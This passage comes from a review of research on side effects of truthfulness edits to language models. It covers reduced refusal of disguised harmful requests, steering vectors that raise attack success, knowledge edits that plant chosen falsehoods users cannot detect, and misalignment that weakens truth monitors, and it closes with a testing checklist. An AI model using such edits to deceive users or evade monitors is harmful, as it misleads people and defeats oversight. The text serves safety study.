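The models still answered about as well from memory, so the edit didn't erase their knowledge. But their scores fell 13 to 21 points when the prompt included an irrelevant document. With the other four methods included, the drop was between 10 and 25 points across all 20 combinations of model and method. This happened even though the researchers had included examples without a document when they built the vectors, to preserve the models' use of their own knowledge.

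The first column counts "Duke" as a success, although the altered document is wrong. Every increase in that column therefore means that a false document can mislead the model more easily. Huang's review describes this conflict between faithfulness and factual accuracy, and here the same edit improves faithfulness and harms accuracy.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness in edits that stop models from refusing harmless requests. The edited models refused plainly harmful requests at almost the same rate as before, so a standard safety test would not have revealed a problem. But they refused disguised harmful requests much less often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score on disguised requests dropped from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36.

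### How far engineers can predict or remove side effects

If side effects come from overlapping directions, measuring the overlap should help predict them. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and vectors for traits such as hallucination, sycophancy and openness. For each vector, they computed its cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction and measured how the vector changed the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards.

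In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, truth vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made one kind of attack succeed more often, and those that pointed towards it made the attack succeed less often. The correlation between a vector's alignment with refusal and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such relationship. An engineer could therefore check a truth vector against the refusal direction before using it, with very little computation.

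Subtracting the shared component from the steering vector, much as Pandey removed a direction from the residual stream, reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the average change under one kind of attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. This may be because refusal involves several directions, or because later layers rebuild the component that was removed. The overlap thus seems to be a good warning sign, but removing it leaves most of the change in place.

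Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which SAE latents can be steered cleanly. Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models and recorded whether each latent's effect on the output was consistent across texts and how many other latents changed along with it. The predictions used only statistics available before steering, such as how close a latent's vector is to those of other latents and how strongly it points towards particular output words.

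The rank correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.40 to 0.59 for consistency and 0.38 to 0.63 for the spread to other latents (1 is a perfect ranking). On new texts, the latents that looked cleanest in Llama-3.1-8B disturbed about 26% fewer other latents, relative to the size of their effect, than those that looked worst, but they were not significantly more consistent. The most useful statistic differed between models, and predictions were weakest in Gemma-2-2B.

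These predictions could help an engineer choose between two latents that seem equally good for reducing hallucination. They can't establish that an edit is safe, because Duan measured changes in other latents and in output scores, not in refusal, sycophancy or factual accuracy.

### Truthfulness on some subjects only

A truth edit is based on labelled examples, so it may help only on the subjects those examples cover. Directions from TruthfulQA did little to improve answers to other factual questions. Research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace particular facts, also suggests that edits generalise poorly. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested editing methods on more than 6,000 real hallucinations across 26 topics. Its tests covered the corrected fact, rewordings, related facts and unrelated knowledge, and most methods had limited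 success. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes edits' ability to generalise as "extremely poor".

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which studies two popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. These methods might, for example, replace "radium" with "krypton" as the element Marie Curie discovered. The researchers trained a single mask that deletes between 4.5% and 15% of the weights in an edited layer. For 68% to 82% of edits not used to train the mask, it made the original answer more probable than the new one again. The old fact must therefore still have been in the model, but the edit had added a strong signal that later attention heads used instead.

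This would explain why a corrected model can give the new answer to one question and then reason from the old answer when asked another. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compared ten editing methods and found that only one could draw any inferences from a new fact, and it scored low. The paper also found that adjusting a single neuron's parameter could affect unrelated knowledge.

Mistakes in the labels can also carry over into the edit. If the labels mark a common misconception as true, the resulting direction should push the model towards it. This is an inference, because none of these studies traced label errors to an edited model's answers. But real labels do contain errors, including those used to train Obeso and colleagues' monitor.

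Accurate labels can still teach the wrong thing if they coincide with another property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes that learn from honest and deceptive instructions, on the assumption that the model lies only when told to. With equal numbers of each instruction, the label agrees with whether the model actually lied at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

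where each $d$ is the share of lies under that instruction. If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 95% of the time under the deceptive one, the agreement is 95%. A probe could then score very well by detecting the instruction and ignoring the truth of the answer. An edit built from such a probe might do nothing about honest errors.

### Fiction, role-play and hypotheticals

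An edit that always pushes a model towards true statements might make it worse at playing a character who is wrong. None of these studies measured this, so the evidence is indirect. *When role playing do models believe what they say* studied Llama-3.3-70B playing characters such as Darwin, using statements that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning the model to play these characters changed the probe's score for such statements by only 0.05. The internal signal still leaned towards "false" while the model stayed in character, so an edit that made the output follow that signal would work against the role.

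The effect could be small, because removing the truth directions barely weakened the persona in Ghosh's experiment. Strengthening a direction might have a larger effect than removing it, but nobody seems to have tried that on a persona.

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested how three ways of reducing hallucination affect creativity. The layer-comparison method DoLa lowered the variety of wording in stories by 2% to 3% in two models and by about 8% in a one-billion-parameter model. Prompting the model to question and revise its own draft raised variety by 2% to 8%. Retrieving documents had no clear effect on the originality of programming solutions. So a model can become more truthful without becoming less creative, depending on the method. These measures don't show whether an edited model can still reason from a premise it represents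 as false, as hypothetical questions require.

### Turning the edit towards falsehood

Most truth edits work in both directions, as Marks and Tegmark's did, so anyone who can make a model more truthful can probably also make it less truthful. When Mahmoud and colleagues reversed their edit at strength 1, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 14.4% to 10.7%.

Knowledge editing allows much finer control over the subject. Researchers often test these methods by inserting false facts, so they can be sure the model learned the new answer from the edit. An example in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. In one experiment by Holmov and colleagues, 98% of such edits succeeded. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies deliberate misuse and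 measures how well false facts take hold in three open models.

Whoever controls the weights can therefore make a model state chosen falsehoods about chosen subjects. A company or government might go further and make a model more truthful in general while exempting a product or a political topic. These studies report no such case, but the concern is reasonable because a model with a good overall accuracy score would attract little suspicion, and users who see only its answers couldn't inspect the edit. Some protection comes from the fact that edited-in falsehoods spread poorly to related questions, so inconsistent answers might expose them. Holmov and colleagues also argue that the structure their mask exploits could help detect unwanted edits.

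Training can also change the truth signal. *When role playing do models believe what they say* examined models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's score for false statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28 on the same scale, more than for neutral statements. A monitor that reads this score would therefore have less to detect. When challenged, the model also defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on, compared with 14% for models fine-tuned to play a character.

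### Whether other methods do less damage

Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects, so edits shouldn't be judged against an alternative that has none. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless common-sense questions raised compliance with AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 2.9%, while steering towards truth at strength 2 raised it to 2.2%. These studies don't compare how much damage steering and fine-tuning do for the same gain in truthfulness, which is the comparison that matters.

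There is some evidence that narrower edits have fewer side effects. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any edit that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target prompts. This was usually the most effective setting for hallucination, and it added few side effects. In Gemma, it cut one type of hallucination by 54.5%.

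However, when Siu and colleagues used conditional steering against bias, the edit often acted on ordinary prompts because they looked so much like the target ones. Edits to individual facts can also have wider effects as they accumulate. *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can forget previous edits and get worse at reasoning and question answering.

### Tests before use

No study described so far runs all of the following tests on a single edit.

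1. Measure correct, wrong and declined answers separately, on subjects and datasets that supplied no labels. Report the results by subject, so that an average can't hide a topic where the edit does nothing or does harm.
2. Compare the edit with random directions of equal size, and reverse the order of the answer options. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used both controls, partly to make sure that its vector changed sycophancy and not just the model's tendency to choose "Agree".
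3. Test refusal on plainly harmful requests and on disguised ones, and check that the model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.
4. Measure sycophancy, bias, political leanings and moral judgment directly. One trait can't stand in for another. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), a training method cut sycophancy by 43% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but refusal also fell by 7%.
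5. Ask the same questions with a correct document, a false one, an irrelevant one and none at all.
6. Give the model fiction, role-play and hypothetical questions that require it to work from a false premise.
7. For edits to particular facts, test rewordings, consequences and unrelated facts, and repeat the tests after many edits.
8. Compare the edit with a plain instruction and with fine-tuning, at the same gain in accuracy.
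9. Repeat everything when the model changes. In the Llama model with emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old truth direction and the new one was about 0.58, so a vector fitted before the training would have pointed well away from the model's new truth direction.
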